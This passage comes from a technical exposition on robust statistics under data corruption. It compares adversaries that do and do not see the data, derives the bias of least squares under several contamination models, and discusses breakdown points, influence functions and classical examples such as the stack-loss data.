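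Blanc and Valiant show that such a random choice always works, up to an error of δ. That is all one needs, because a method that withstands every sample-oblivious adversary also withstands one picked at random. The fourth power of n comes from two requirements:

- **Making the samples nearly independent.** Suppose someone reveals k of the corrupted samples. Given these, any n of the others are close to independent, with an error of about n√(ln D/2k). (In the coin example, revealing one toss is enough.) Keeping this error below δ takes k of order n² ln D/δ².
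- **Staying within the budget.** The k revealed samples also carry information about the clean data, so the adversary's changes may no longer look affordable to someone who knows them. This adds an error of about n√(k ln D/2m), and keeping it below δ takes m of order n²k ln D/δ².

Substituting the value of k into the last expression gives n⁴(ln D)²/δ⁴.

The converse is much easier. An adaptive adversary can always do at least as well as a sample-oblivious one, up to a small error, by following the sample-oblivious adversary's rule and ignoring the data they see. The only difficulty is that the rule keeps to the budget on average but may exceed it on a particular data set. Undoing about 5√m changes fixes this, and if m is much larger than n², a random subsample of n is unlikely to contain any of the affected samples.

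The theorem is more useful as theory than as a guide to how much data to collect. With n = 1000, δ = 0.1 and D = 2, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ samples, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Blanc and Valiant still suggest that practitioners who are unsure which kind of adversary they face try subsampling, and it may well help at far smaller sample sizes than the proof requires.

Canonne and colleagues point out that keeping a data set secret would be a partial defence against data poisoning if an adversary who sees the data is strictly more powerful than one who does not. Blanc and Valiant's theorem implies that secrecy can reduce the number of samples the learner needs by at most a polynomial factor, provided that D is not enormous.

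### Tasks where seeing the data helps

Some increase in the sample size is unavoidable against an adaptive adversary. Blanc and Valiant illustrate this with the problem of estimating how many values a uniform distribution can take, such as the number K of different tickets in a box from which someone draws with replacement. Repeated tickets start to appear after about √K draws, so one can estimate K from the first repeats. This still works if a sample-oblivious adversary may delete half of the distribution. But an adaptive adversary who may delete half of the draws can remove every ticket that appears more than once. The remaining tickets look as if they came from a much larger box, so the learner needs on the order of K draws, roughly the square of the number needed against the oblivious adversary. The exponent of 4 in the general theorem may be too high, but it cannot fall below 2.

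In this example the adversary deletes samples, which Huber's adversary cannot do. Canonne and colleagues found a gap that remains even when the adversary can only add samples. They study Gaussian mean testing, in which the learner must decide from samples of a d-dimensional normal distribution with identity covariance whether its mean is zero or has length at least Δ. On clean data, about √d/Δ² samples are enough, and it is enough to check whether their average is unusually far from zero. A single corrupted sample can make this test give the wrong answer, even after the learner removes obvious outliers.

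Against an adaptive adversary, the best robust test needs about √d/Δ² or dα²/Δ⁴ samples, whichever is larger. The formula for the oblivious adversary is more complicated, and for some values of α and Δ it gives a smaller number. If α and Δ are both about 1/√d, the test needs about n = d^1.5 samples against the oblivious adversary and about d² = n^(4/3) against the adaptive one. With d = 10,000 and α = Δ = 0.01, that is about a million samples against the oblivious adversary and a hundred million against the adaptive one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

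The simple test shows why seeing the data helps the adversary. Even when the true mean is zero, the average of the clean samples points in a random direction. An adversary who sees the samples can add points along this direction to make the average longer, or in the opposite direction to make it shorter. An adversary who commits in advance does not know the direction.

This gap matters less for efficient tests and for estimation. The test that needs fewer samples against the oblivious adversary is not computationally efficient, and Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that efficient tests need about as many samples against Huber's adversary as against an adaptive one. The gap disappears if the learner has to estimate the mean instead of testing whether it is zero, because estimation to within Δ takes about d/Δ² samples against either adversary. Canonne and colleagues note that the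 same seems to hold for other estimation problems, including linear regression.

For some tasks, no amount of extra data makes up for the adversary seeing the sample. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) considers a learner who knows that the clean distribution belongs to a certain class and must find a distribution close to it. It proves that, for a class taken from Ben-David and colleagues (2023), no number of samples is enough if the adversary sees the data before adding points, although finitely many are enough if it does not. The same adversary defeats every learner and does not need to know the true distribution.

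The proof starts from an adversary who deletes samples to make data from one distribution look like data from another. Reversing the roles gives an adversary who adds the points that the first one would have deleted.

This is consistent with the general equivalence because the distributions in this class have unbounded support. An adversary who can add any point has infinitely many options, so D is infinite and the formula gives no finite m. Lechner and colleagues conclude that some dependence on domain size is unavoidable, and they describe their task as somewhat contrived. The same caveat applies to regression, where a response can in theory be any real number, but in practice a computer stores it with finite precision. If the adversary can change only a 64-bit response, ln D is about 44.

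### What the equivalence does not compare

Blanc and Valiant's theorem compares an adversary who sees the data with one who does not, when both face the same limits on what they may change. It does not relate adversaries who may make different kinds of changes, and in regression the kind of change allowed can matter more than whether the adversary sees the data.

An adaptive adversary who sees all the data and may change any αn responses, but no features, has an oblivious counterpart in the non-uniform model, where the probability of corrupting a response may depend on its features. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that an error of order σ(√(d/n) + α) is unavoidable even against this oblivious adversary. A standard method that Dalalyan and Thompson studied achieves this rate against the adaptive adversary, up to a logarithmic factor in d. Seeing the data therefore helps the adversary very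 little when only responses can be corrupted. Requiring the probability of corruption to be the same at every feature value helps the learner far more than hiding the data does, because a consistent estimator then exists when α is a small constant.

Feature-independent corruption does not fit the framework, which assigns a weight to each change separately and limits the total. Suppose every change has the same weight, and the adversary can add 100 to a response or subtract 100 from it at any load. Then the adversary can also add 100 at heavy loads and subtract 100 at light ones, which makes the corruption depend on load. No assignment of weights to single changes rules out this combination, because independence is a property of the whole pattern of changes.

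The theorem therefore does not extend guarantees for feature-independent corruption to whole-pair contamination, and no other theorem could do so in general. Under feature-independent corruption, a method's error can go to zero for any α below 1. If collecting more data and subsampling made such a method withstand whole-pair contamination, its error would go to zero there too, which is impossible for any fixed α above zero when there is ordinary noise.

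## How corrupted samples move the least-squares solution

An adversary who never sees the data can still move the least-squares fit arbitrarily far. We can show this in a few lines of algebra if we assume the learner has infinitely many samples, because averages then equal expectations and any remaining error is bias.

### The bias formula

On clean data, least squares converges to E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[yx]. The derivation uses only the normal equations, so the limit holds even when the linear model is false. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) makes this point for any joint distribution with an invertible E[xxᵀ], and *Models as Approximations I* (2014) treats least squares as a function that turns a joint distribution of features and response into a list of coefficients. The same formula therefore gives the limit under the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ, provided that the averages involved are finite.

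Write w∞ for the solution on infinitely many contaminated samples, and M for the second-moment matrix of the features in the mixture:

M = (1 − α)E_P[xxᵀ] + αE_Q[xxᵀ].

Let r = y − ⟨w*, x⟩ be the difference between a response and its value on the true line. This is the noise ε for a clean sample and can be anything for a corrupted one.

The normal equations for the mixture are M w∞ = E[yx]. Subtracting M w* from both sides gives

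M(w∞ − w*) = E[x r] = (1 − α)E_P[xε] + αE_Q[x r].

The clean term is zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the features. What is left is

w∞ − w* = M⁻¹ · α · E_Q[x r].

The matrix M is invertible for every Q if the clean features vary in every direction, because corrupted samples can only add to it.

The formula puts no limit on r. Doubling the distance of every corrupted response from the true line doubles the error, because M contains only features and does not change. A small α reduces the error by a constant factor, which a larger r can always offset.

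Each sample's features times its residual act as a pull on the coefficients. At w*, the pulls of the clean samples average to zero, so nothing opposes the pull of the corrupted samples. Moving the fit away from w* changes every residual and creates an opposing pull of M(w − w*), which grows in proportion to the distance. The least-squares solution is the point where the two pulls balance. If the corrupted samples pull a thousand times harder, the solution is a thousand times further from w*.

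The error in the least-squares solution depends on the average E_Q[x r], so corruption can be large without moving the solution. In Tukey's mixture, for example, the corrupted errors average to zero at every value of the features, so E_Q[x r] is zero.

If the corrupted samples have the same feature distribution as the clean ones, the formula has an even simpler form. Let w_Q be the least-squares solution on the corrupted samples alone. Then

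w∞ = (1 − α)w* + αw_Q.

If the true slope is 2 and α = 0.01, an adversary who wants the learner to find a slope of 7 needs corrupted samples with a slope of 502, because 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 502 = 7.

The shifted least-squares solution is still the best linear predictor, under squared loss, for data from the contaminated mixture. But the learner wants to recover w* or to predict well on clean data.

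### Adding a constant to some responses

Norman and colleagues give a very simple example of version (c), in which the corruption is independent of the features. There is one feature, which is 0 or 2 with equal probability. There is no ordinary noise, and the learner fits a line through the origin. With probability α, the adversary adds

b = C/α

to the response, where C can be any number. The average of b over all samples is C, so the rarer the corruption, the larger it is.

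The feature has mean 1 and mean square 2, so M = 2. Because b is independent of x, αE_Q[x r] is 1 × α × C/α = C. The solution is therefore

w∞ = w* + C/2.

Writing out the expected loss over the mixture gives the same answer:

E[½(wx − y)²] = ½E[((w − w*)x − b)²] = (w − w*)² − C(w − w*) + ½E[b²].

Its derivative, 2(w − w*) − C, is zero at w = w* + C/2. (Norman and colleagues print the middle term with a plus sign and leave out the last ½, but the minimum they state is correct.)

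With α = 0.01 and C = 10, the adversary shifts one response in a hundred by 1000, and the slope is off by 5. If w* = 2, the data look like this:

| x | Clean response (99 in 100) | Corrupted response (1 in 100) | Average response | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1000 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1004 | 14 | 14 |

Every line through the origin predicts 0 at x = 0, so the samples there have no effect on the slope. At x = 2 the average response is 14, and least squares matches it with a slope of 7. The two average responses lie on the line 10 + 2x, so a fit with an intercept would recover the true slope of 2.

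The wrong slope, w = 7, fits the contaminated data only slightly better than the correct slope, w = 2. Its expected loss is 4975 rather than 5000, an improvement of 0.5%. On clean data, moving from w = 2 to w = 7 raises the prediction error from 0 to 25.

The adversary can cause the same slope error at any α above zero. It has to add 10,000 to a response at α = 0.001 and 10 million at α = 0.000001. Norman and colleagues conclude that the prediction error of least squares can be arbitrarily large for any α between 0 and 1, even with infinitely many samples.

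With any number of features, feature-independent corruption moves the solution by

w∞ − w* = E[b] · M⁻¹E[x].

The adversary controls only the number E[b], and the features determine the vector that E[b] multiplies. The adversary can therefore choose how far the solution moves, but only along one line. For example, suppose there are two uncorrelated features, household income with a mean above zero and household size measured from its average. Then the adversary can shift the income coefficient by any amount, but the household size coefficient stays correct.

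Ordinary faults of this kind tend to do much less damage. Suppose the spring's loads are 1, 2, 3 and 4 kg, equally often, and a loose wire adds 5 cm to 5 per cent of the readings. Then E[b] is 0.25, and the mean load divided by the mean squared load is 2.5/7.5, so the slope rises by 0.25 × 2.5/7.5 ≈ 0.083, from 2 to 2.083.

### Corruption that depends on the features

If the features are centred, E[x] is zero and the previous adversary cannot move the solution. In version (b), the adversary can still move it by letting the corruption depend on x.

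Suppose the features are clean and centred, and the adversary adds Kx to each corrupted response. Then E_Q[x r] is K times the mean square of x, and M is the mean square of x. Dividing αE_Q[x r] by M gives a slope error of αK.

For example, let x be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let w* = 2, α = 0.01 and K = 500. Clean responses are 2 and −2, and corrupted ones are 502 and −502. The fitted slope is 7. The corruption averages zero over all samples, so the average response is correct, and fitting an intercept as well would give an intercept of zero and the same slope.

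With d features, the adversary chooses a list k of d numbers and adds ⟨k, x⟩ to a corrupted response. The same cancellation gives

w∞ = w* + αk.

The adversary can now choose the direction as well as the distance, and so can make least squares converge to any coefficients. Suppose the true coefficients of income and household size are 0.3 and 0.1, and the adversary wants higher income to appear to reduce spending, with a coefficient of −0.2. If they control 1 per cent of the responses, they can choose k = (−50, 0). Least squares then converges to −0.2 for income and the correct 0.1 for household size.

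The shift is unbounded only because the corruption can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the gauge that records the responses can be wrong by at most B. With one feature, the adversary shifts the slope most by adding B to the corrupted responses when x is positive and subtracting B when x is negative. For a standard normal feature, the slope is then off by about 0.8αB, which is 0.8 for α = 0.01 and B = 100. A physical limit on the responses therefore limits the error too, although that limit may be too large to be very useful.

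A clerk who records millimetres instead of centimetres produces this kind of corruption by accident. The corrupted readings have a slope of 20 instead of 2, so if they make up 5 per cent of the data, the fitted slope is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9. This calculation holds even though the loads are not centred, because the corruption is proportional to the load. The 45 per cent error is serious and more data will not reduce it, but a deliberate adversary could cause a much larger error with the same readings.

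So least squares is not consistent in this version, unlike the estimator that Diakonikolas and colleagues constructed.

### Corrupted features and leverage

In version (a), the adversary also chooses the features of corrupted samples. To see what this adds, let the clean feature be standard normal, let w* = 0, and put every corrupted sample at the same point (x₀, y₀). The true line is flat, so r = y₀ for the corrupted samples. The mean square of the feature is now 1 − α + αx₀², and the fitted slope is

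αx₀y₀ / (1 − α + αx₀²).

With α = 0.01 and the point (100, 1000), the least-squares slope is 1000/100.99 = 9.90. The line from the origin through the corrupted point has slope 10, so one per cent of the samples almost completely determine the fit.

The reason is that least squares weights each sample's slope by its squared feature. The fitted slope is

(1 − λ)w* + λ · y₀/x₀, where λ = αx₀² / (1 − α + αx₀²).

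The weight λ is the corrupted samples' share of the total squared feature. At x₀, these samples move the fitted value a fraction λ of the way from the true line to y₀. The ability of samples with extreme features to pull the fit in this way is called leverage. In a data set with αn corrupted samples at x₀, each has leverage λ/(αn) in the textbook sense.

Leverage also affected the fit to the four spring readings. The 4 kg load contributes 16 of the 30 kg² in the sum of squared loads, so when the unit error raised the reading at that load by 73.8 cm, the fitted value there rose by 16/30 of this, or 39.4 cm. The same error in the 1 kg reading would have raised the fitted value at 1 kg by only 2.5 cm.

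Extreme features are not always the most harmful ones. The table keeps α = 0.01 and y₀ = 1000 and varies x₀.

| x₀ | Weight λ | Slope of the corrupted samples, y₀/x₀ | Fitted slope | Distance of corrupted samples from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1000 | 10.0 | 990 |
| 3 | 8.3% | 333 | 27.8 | 917 |
| 10 | 50.3% | 100 | 50.3 | 497 |
| 30 | 90.1% | 33.3 | 30.0 | 99 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 10 | 9.90 | 9.8 |

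For a fixed response, the fitted slope is largest when x₀ is about 10. At smaller x₀ the corrupted samples have little leverage, and at larger x₀ a line with a small slope is enough to fit them, even though their leverage is high.

The first and last rows have nearly the same slope, but only the first would look suspicious in a plot of residuals. The corrupted samples are 990 away from the fitted line at x₀ = 1, but only 9.8 away at x₀ = 100. At x₀ = 100, the line fits the clean samples so badly that their residuals have a standard deviation of about 9.9 even without ordinary noise. Fitting by least squares and then deleting the samples with the largest residuals would therefore delete mostly clean ones there.

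With many features, the corrupted samples need not look extreme. Suppose there are 100 independent standard normal features, and the adversary sets all of them to 1 in every corrupted sample. Each value is ordinary, and the feature vector has length 10, about the same as for a clean sample. Replacing x₀² by the squared length gives λ = 0.01 × 100/1.99, or 50 per cent. The corrupted samples have this much leverage because their feature vectors all point in the same direction, while the clean samples' leverage is spread across all directions.

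*The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015) distinguishes good leverage points, which have unusual features but follow the model, from bad leverage points, which have unusual features and do not follow it, and from vertical outliers, which have ordinary features and a wrong response. Good leverage points do not harm least squares, because they have r = 0 on average and so add nothing to E_Q[x r]. They also increase M, which reduces the shift that other samples cause. For the trimmed method that the paper analyses, the pattern is roughly the reverse.

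An influence function is the rate at which an estimate moves when one adds a tiny share of samples at a single point. For least squares, it follows from the bias formula by letting α go to zero:

E_P[xxᵀ]⁻¹ x₀ (y₀ − ⟨w*, x₀⟩).

The influence function is unbounded in both the features and the response. But it leaves out the effect of the corrupted samples on M, so it can greatly overstate the shift at any given α. At the point (100, 1000) its value is 100,000, which gives an estimated slope of 1000 for α = 0.01, while the actual slope is 9.90.

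Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) write in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* that a small fraction of outliers in either the responses or the features can arbitrarily bias least squares. When only the features are wrong, however, the size of the true coefficients w* limits the error, so for a fixed w* the error can be unlimited only if some responses are wrong. Suppose that the true slope is 2, every reading is correct, and one load in a hundred is recorded in grams instead of kilograms. The wrong loads are a thousand times too large, so they have nearly all the weight in the fit, and the fitted slope falls to 0.0022. Whatever values replaced those loads, the slope would stay between about −2.01 and 2.01 if the reading errors are negligible, because the average squared fitted value never exceeds the average squared response and at least 99 per cent of the samples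 have correct loads.

Diakonikolas and colleagues use the same kind of point contamination to show that even median regression has unbounded error in version (a). They let both x₀ and the slope y₀/x₀ go to infinity.

### Replacing the response

Version (d) lets the adversary replace a response with any value unrelated to the features. With centred features this has surprisingly little effect, though it sounds at least as bad as adding a constant.

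Since the replaced response is independent of x and x has mean zero, E_Q[yx] is zero. The corrupted samples on their own have a slope of zero, so

w∞ = (1 − α)w*.

The fitted coefficients are the true ones multiplied by 1 − α. With α = 0.01 and a true slope of 2, the fitted slope is 1.98, whether the gauge sticks at 99.9 or at 10 million. The ratios between coefficients remain correct, so a learner could still tell which feature matters most. A learner who knew α and the kind of corruption could recover w* exactly by dividing by 1 − α.

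Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance in the Presence of Outliers*, study a model that includes this case. (They use ε for the corrupted fraction, and their α is the number of samples per feature.) The features are independent standard normal variables, and a corrupted response follows the coefficients βw* with its own noise, where β is at least zero. If β = 0, the response is unrelated to the features. They let the number of samples and the number of features grow together, and then let the ratio between them grow. In our notation, the least-squares solution approaches

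(1 − α + αβ)w*.

The remaining squared error is α²(1 − β)² times the squared length of w*. For β = 0 and 30 per cent corruption, this factor is 0.09, however noisy the outliers are. The clerk's unit error corresponds to β = 10, which scales w* by 1 + 9α, as before.

Vilucchio and colleagues prove that a ridge penalty can correct the length of the solution and recover w* only if β is above 1, even with the best choice of penalty. The penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients to the loss, which shrinks the coefficients. This helps if the corrupted samples have made them too large, but if β is below 1 they are already too small. A negative penalty could enlarge them, but choosing its size requires clean data or some other way of knowing the length of w*.

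If the features are not centred, version (d) is as dangerous as the others, because the average replaced response moves the solution by a further αE_Q[y] · M⁻¹E[x]. For the spring with loads of 1 to 4 kg and a gauge that sticks at 99.9 in 5 per cent of readings, the slope is 1.9 + 0.05 × 99.9/3 = 3.57. If the gauge could stick at any value, the slope could also take any value.

### Which versions allow unbounded error

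The maximum bias of an estimator is the largest distance between its infinite-data solution and the truth, over every Q that the model allows. *On the maximum bias functions of MM-estimates and constrained M-estimates of regression* (2007) defines it for whole-pair contamination. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) defines the asymptotic breakdown point as the smallest α at which the maximum bias is infinite. Under whole-pair contamination, the maximum bias of least squares is infinite for every α above zero, so least squares has a breakdown point of zero.

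The same is true in version (b), and therefore in every model that contains it, including the non-uniform and total-variation models. In versions (c) and (d), the answer depends on whether the features are centred. The table assumes a fixed α between 0 and 1, a line without an intercept, and corrupted samples with finite averages. (If b follows a Cauchy distribution, for example, least squares never settles on any solution, even with centred features.)

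| Version | Solution on the corrupted samples alone, centred features | Error of least squares, centred features | Error of least squares, features not centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Whole-pair contamination | Anything | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| (b) Clean features, dependent response | Anything | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| (c) Feature-independent corruption | w* | Zero | Unbounded |
| (d) Replaced response | 0 | α‖w*‖ | Unbounded |

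## Finite samples: when least squares is wrong and when it is only noisy

The bias formula describes least squares on infinitely many samples. On a data set of fixed size n, corruption that would average out in the long run can also ruin the estimate, even if it affects only one reading.

### One corrupted response

Adding b centimetres to the 4 kg reading in the original table of four spring measurements changes the fitted slope from 2.02 to 2.02 + 4b/30. The slope grows without limit as b increases, and at b = 7500 it is about 1002. With several features, the coefficients change by b(Σᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹xₖ, where xₖ holds the features of the altered sample, so the change is still proportional to b.

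The breakdown point measures this kind of fragility. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace the concept to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. Hampel's definition concerned infinite data, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a version for finite samples in 1983. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, states it as follows. Take a data set X of n samples and an estimator T. Replace any m of the samples with arbitrary values and call the result X′. Let β(m) be the supremum of ‖T(X′) − T(X)‖ over all such replacements. The breakdown point is then

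min { m/n : β(m) is infinite }.

This definition involves no probabilities, and it measures how far the estimate moves from its value on the original data, not its distance from w*. It also lets the adversary look at the data, choose which samples to replace, and change their features as well as their responses. Changing one response is enough to break least squares, even without these extra powers, so its breakdown point is 1/n. This is 25 per cent for four readings and tends to zero as n grows, which matches the breakdown point of least squares under whole-pair contamination.

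The mean is a least-squares fit whose only feature equals 1, so it has the same weakness. Leroy and Rousseeuw, in *A New Algorithm for Resistant Regression*, give the sample 21, 23, 25, 26, 26, 299. Its mean is 70, but the estimate that minimizes the median squared residual is 24.5. This method, called least median of squares, has a breakdown point close to 50 per cent in large samples. No sensible estimator can have a higher breakdown point, because when more than half the data are bad, one cannot tell which part is good.

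A breakdown point of 1/n does not mean that a given mistake does as much harm in a large data set as in a small one. With 4,000 spring readings, a thousand at each load, adding b to one 4 kg reading moves the slope by only 4b/30,000. Moving it by 1 takes an error of 7.5 cm with four readings and 75 metres with 4,000. The influence function, also Hampel's idea, describes this side of the matter. Its finite-sample counterpart, which Rousseeuw uses, is n times the change in the estimate when one adds a single sample. For a least-squares line through the origin and a new sample (x₀, y₀), this is

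n · x₀(y₀ − ŵx₀) / (Σᵢxᵢ² + x₀²).

For large n, the influence of one sample on the slope shrinks like 1/n, and the adversary makes up for this by choosing a larger y₀.

Under Huber contamination, the probability of at least one corrupted sample is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 0.01, this is 63 per cent at n = 100 and 99 per cent at n = 460. For small α, it is about 63 per cent when n = 1/α, so a million records with a one-in-a-million error rate probably include a bad one. If no samples are corrupted, least squares has its usual clean-data error. Otherwise the error depends on b, which the adversary chose.

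### Fitting an intercept

Norman and colleagues claim that least squares can fail even with infinitely many samples. They base this claim on an example with an uncentred feature that is either 0 or 2 and a fit with no intercept.

With an intercept, the error of the slope is

Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(εᵢ + bᵢ) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average feature. The mean of b drops out, as any uniform shift of the responses does. If b is independent of the features and has a finite mean, the slope therefore has no bias at any sample size. (If b depends on the features, as in version (b), an intercept does not help.) What is left is variance, and for large n the variance of the slope is about

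(σ² + Var(b)) / (n · Var(x)).

The corruption acts as extra noise in least squares. In the example with α = 0.01 and a shift of 1000, the variance of b is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1000² = 9900, the variance of x is 1 and there is no ordinary noise, so the standard error of the slope is √(9900/n), or about 1 at n = 10,000. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 990,000 samples, whereas 100 are enough with clean data and ordinary noise of σ = 1.

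The table compares the two fits when the true slope is 2. The last column gives the shift the adversary would need at each sample size to keep the standard error at 10 in the fit with an intercept.

| n | Through the origin: average slope | Standard error | With an intercept: average slope | Standard error | Shift for a standard error of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 7.0 | 2 | 9.9 | 1,005 |
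| 10,000 | 7 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.99 | 10,050 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.10 | 100,500 |

The fit through the origin is wrong, while the fit with an intercept is only noisy, and the difference matters to someone who sees only the output. At n = 10,000 the first fit typically gives a slope near 7 with a standard error of 0.7, so the true value is seven standard errors away. The second might give 1.3 or 2.8 with a standard error of 1, which is large enough for a reader to see that the estimate is unreliable. The standard error also reveals the problem in small samples. If n = 100, half the features are 0 and half are 2, and a single response at x = 2 is corrupted, the fitted slope is 12 with a standard error of 10.

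With few samples, the biased fit can be more accurate than the fit with an intercept. At n = 100, their root-mean-square errors are 8.6 and 9.9, and the errors are equal at about 200 samples.

Adding an intercept corrects the slope but not the predictions. In the example, the fit with an intercept converges to 10 + 2x because the intercept absorbs the average corruption of 10. On clean data every prediction is then 10 too high, and the expected prediction error, half the mean squared difference, is 50. The fit through the origin, 7x, has an error of only 25. A learner who knows that the true line passes through the origin, as it does for the spring, can discard the fitted intercept and predict with 2x, which has zero error. But in many problems the true intercept is unknown, and the fitted one converges to the true intercept plus the mean of b, which the adversary can make any number.

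The extra noise from ordinary faults is manageable. For example, the loose wire adds 5 cm to 5 per cent of the readings, which have a reading error of 0.3 cm. This raises the variance of the response around the line from 0.09 to about 1.28, so a learner who fits an intercept needs 14 times as many readings to estimate the slope as precisely.

### The order of the quantifiers

Does least squares with an intercept withstand feature-independent corruption? That depends on whether the corruption or the sample size comes first. Both of these statements are true for a fixed α between 0 and 1:

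- For every corruption with finite variance and every tolerance t > 0, the probability that the slope is within t of the truth goes to 1 as n grows.
- For every n and every number M, there is a corruption with finite variance for which the slope error exceeds M with probability as close as one likes to 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

(For the second, let b be uniform between B and 2B in the corrupted samples, so that the shifts cancel only by coincidence, and make B large enough. The sample features must not all be equal, which for a feature of 0 or 2 is almost certain unless n is tiny.)

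The statements are compatible because the n needed in the first one depends on the corruption. An estimator that satisfies the first is consistent for each corruption separately, but it may not have one sample size that works for all of them. Least squares doesn't, because an adversary who knows n can keep the standard error constant by increasing the shift in proportion to √n, as the last column of the table shows.

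A cap on the corruption changes this. If |b| is never more than B, the variance of b is at most αB², and a learner can plan for a standard error of t with

n = (σ² + αB²) / (t² · Var(x)).

With α = 0.01, B = 1000, t = 0.1 and a feature of variance 1, that comes to a million samples, plus a hundred if σ = 1.

d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, prove a guarantee of the stronger type for a different estimator, which minimizes the Huber loss. The adversary first writes down all n noise values. A share 1 − α of them must be at most 1 in size and the rest can be anything. Only then does someone draw Gaussian features. If n is at least a large constant times d/(1 − α)², the estimation error is of order

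√(d/n) / (1 − α)

whatever values the adversary wrote down. (In the paper α is the clean fraction, so its formula has α where this one has 1 − α.) The size of the outliers does not appear in the bound, whereas for least squares it is the quantity that matters most.

### Corruption with infinite variance

If the variance of b is infinite, the standard error formula does not apply, and the slope error may never go to zero.

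Suppose the feature is still 0 or 2, equally often, and b for the corrupted samples comes from a Cauchy distribution with scale 100, which puts half its draws within 100 of zero. Each corrupted sample then adds b/n or −b/n to the slope error. A sum of independent Cauchy variables is also Cauchy, with scale equal to the sum of their scales. With αn corrupted samples, the slope error therefore has scale αn × 100/n = 100α, which is 1 for α = 0.01. So the slope is off by more than 1 in half of all data sets and by more than 10 in about one in sixteen, however many samples each data set contains.

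Infinite variance alone does not make least squares inconsistent. Suppose the probability that |b| exceeds a large value t falls in proportion to t^(−a). The largest of n draws is then of order n^(1/a). When a is below 2, the few largest draws dominate the sum, and dividing by n leaves a slope error of order n^(1/a − 1), which goes to zero if a is above 1.

| Tail exponent a | Mean and variance of b | Slope error as n grows |
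|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Both finite | Shrinks like 1/√n |
| 1.5 | Finite mean, infinite variance | Shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times the data |
| 1 (Cauchy) | Neither exists | Stays the same size |
| 0.5 | Neither exists | Grows in proportion to n |

Finite variance therefore gives the usual rate, and a finite mean is enough for the slope error to go to zero as the sample grows. In the last row, more data makes the fit worse.

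The second moment also matters in *Distribution-free robust linear regression*, where Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy study heavy-tailed responses without assuming anything about the features. They show that a non-trivial guarantee is possible exactly when the second moment of the response, given the features, is bounded. This limit applies to every method, not only least squares. It is consistent with the result of d'Orsi and colleagues, which covers noise without even a first moment, because they assume Gaussian or otherwise well-spread features and corruption that does not depend on them.

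### A simulation with uncentred features

Norman and colleagues tested their argument on artificial data with five features. Each feature is uniform between −1/√5 and 0, so it is far from centred, with mean −0.22 and standard deviation 0.13. The true coefficients come from the unit ball, and the ordinary noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The adversary adds 100,000 to each response with probability α, which is 0.01 in one experiment and 0.7 in the other.

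They compare three methods, all of which process the samples one at a time and adjust the coefficients a little after each:

1. Gradient steps on the squared loss.
2. The same steps on the Huber loss, without centring the features.
3. Steps on the Huber loss after subtracting a running average from the features.

All three methods use the same step sizes and number of samples. The authors repeat each experiment 15 times, plot confidence intervals, and conclude that the third method is clearly better than the other two.

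With infinite data, the unrestricted least-squares solution without an intercept would be about 1,900 away from w* for α = 0.01, and about 131,000 away for α = 0.7. The experiment cannot show errors this large because the first method projects the coefficients back into a ball known to contain w* whenever they leave it. If that ball has radius 1, the distance from w* is never more than 2. The plots can therefore show that the squared loss fails, but not that its error is unbounded.

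The comparison also lacks a squared-loss fit with centred features, which would have separated the bias from the noise. Such a fit is consistent here, but by the variance formula it would need about 3 trillion samples at α = 0.01, and 63 trillion at α = 0.7, to estimate all five coefficients to within a typical distance of 0.1. On clean data, a hundred would be enough. Norman and colleagues are therefore right to recommend against the squared loss in this setting, though with centred features the problem is variance rather than the bias in their example.

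### Classical data sets

In the Belgian telephone data, the corruption depends on the feature, which is the year. Breheny's *Robust regression* reports that the figures for 1964 to 1969 record the total length of the calls instead of their number, and these six years fall mostly late in the series.

The position of the six bad years explains most of the damage. The squared distances of the 24 years from their midpoint add up to 1150, and the signed distances of the six bad years add up to 30. An excess of b in each bad year therefore raises the least-squares slope by 30b/1150. The gap between the least-squares slope of 5.04 and the least-trimmed-squares slope of 1.16 corresponds to an average excess of roughly 150 units. If the same excess had fallen on 1959 to 1964, the signed distances would have summed to zero and the slope would have stayed near 1.16. If it had fallen on the last six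 years, the slope would have risen to about 8.

If the six bad years had been chosen at random, the sum of their distances would have had mean zero and standard deviation 15. The actual sum, 30, is two standard deviations from the mean, so this much damage would not be very surprising under independent corruption. But the standard error gives less protection here than in the {0, 2} example. Tel Aviv University reports it as 1.66, so the robust slope is 2.3 standard errors below the least-squares slope, far enough that a reader would normally rule it out.

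Leroy and Rousseeuw use another famous data set, 21 observations of a plant that oxidizes ammonia to nitric acid. The response is the stack loss, a measure of the ammonia that escapes. They fit the data by least squares, by least median of squares, and by least squares again after dropping the five observations that the second fit flags as outliers.

| Feature | Least squares | Least median of squares | Least squares without the five |
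|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of operation | 0.716 | 0.714 | 0.686 |
| Cooling-water temperature | 1.295 | 0.357 | 0.567 |
| Acid concentration | −0.152 | 0.000 | −0.017 |

The coefficient of the rate of operation hardly changes, but that of the water temperature falls by more than half. Most statisticians who have analysed these data regard observations 1, 3, 4 and 21 as outliers, and some add observation 2. These outliers cannot be identified from the least-squares residuals, because the largest is 2.2 times the estimated noise level, below the usual cut-off of 2.5. In the least-median-of-squares fit, the residuals of observations 1, 3, 4 and 21 are between 6 and 8 times the noise level.

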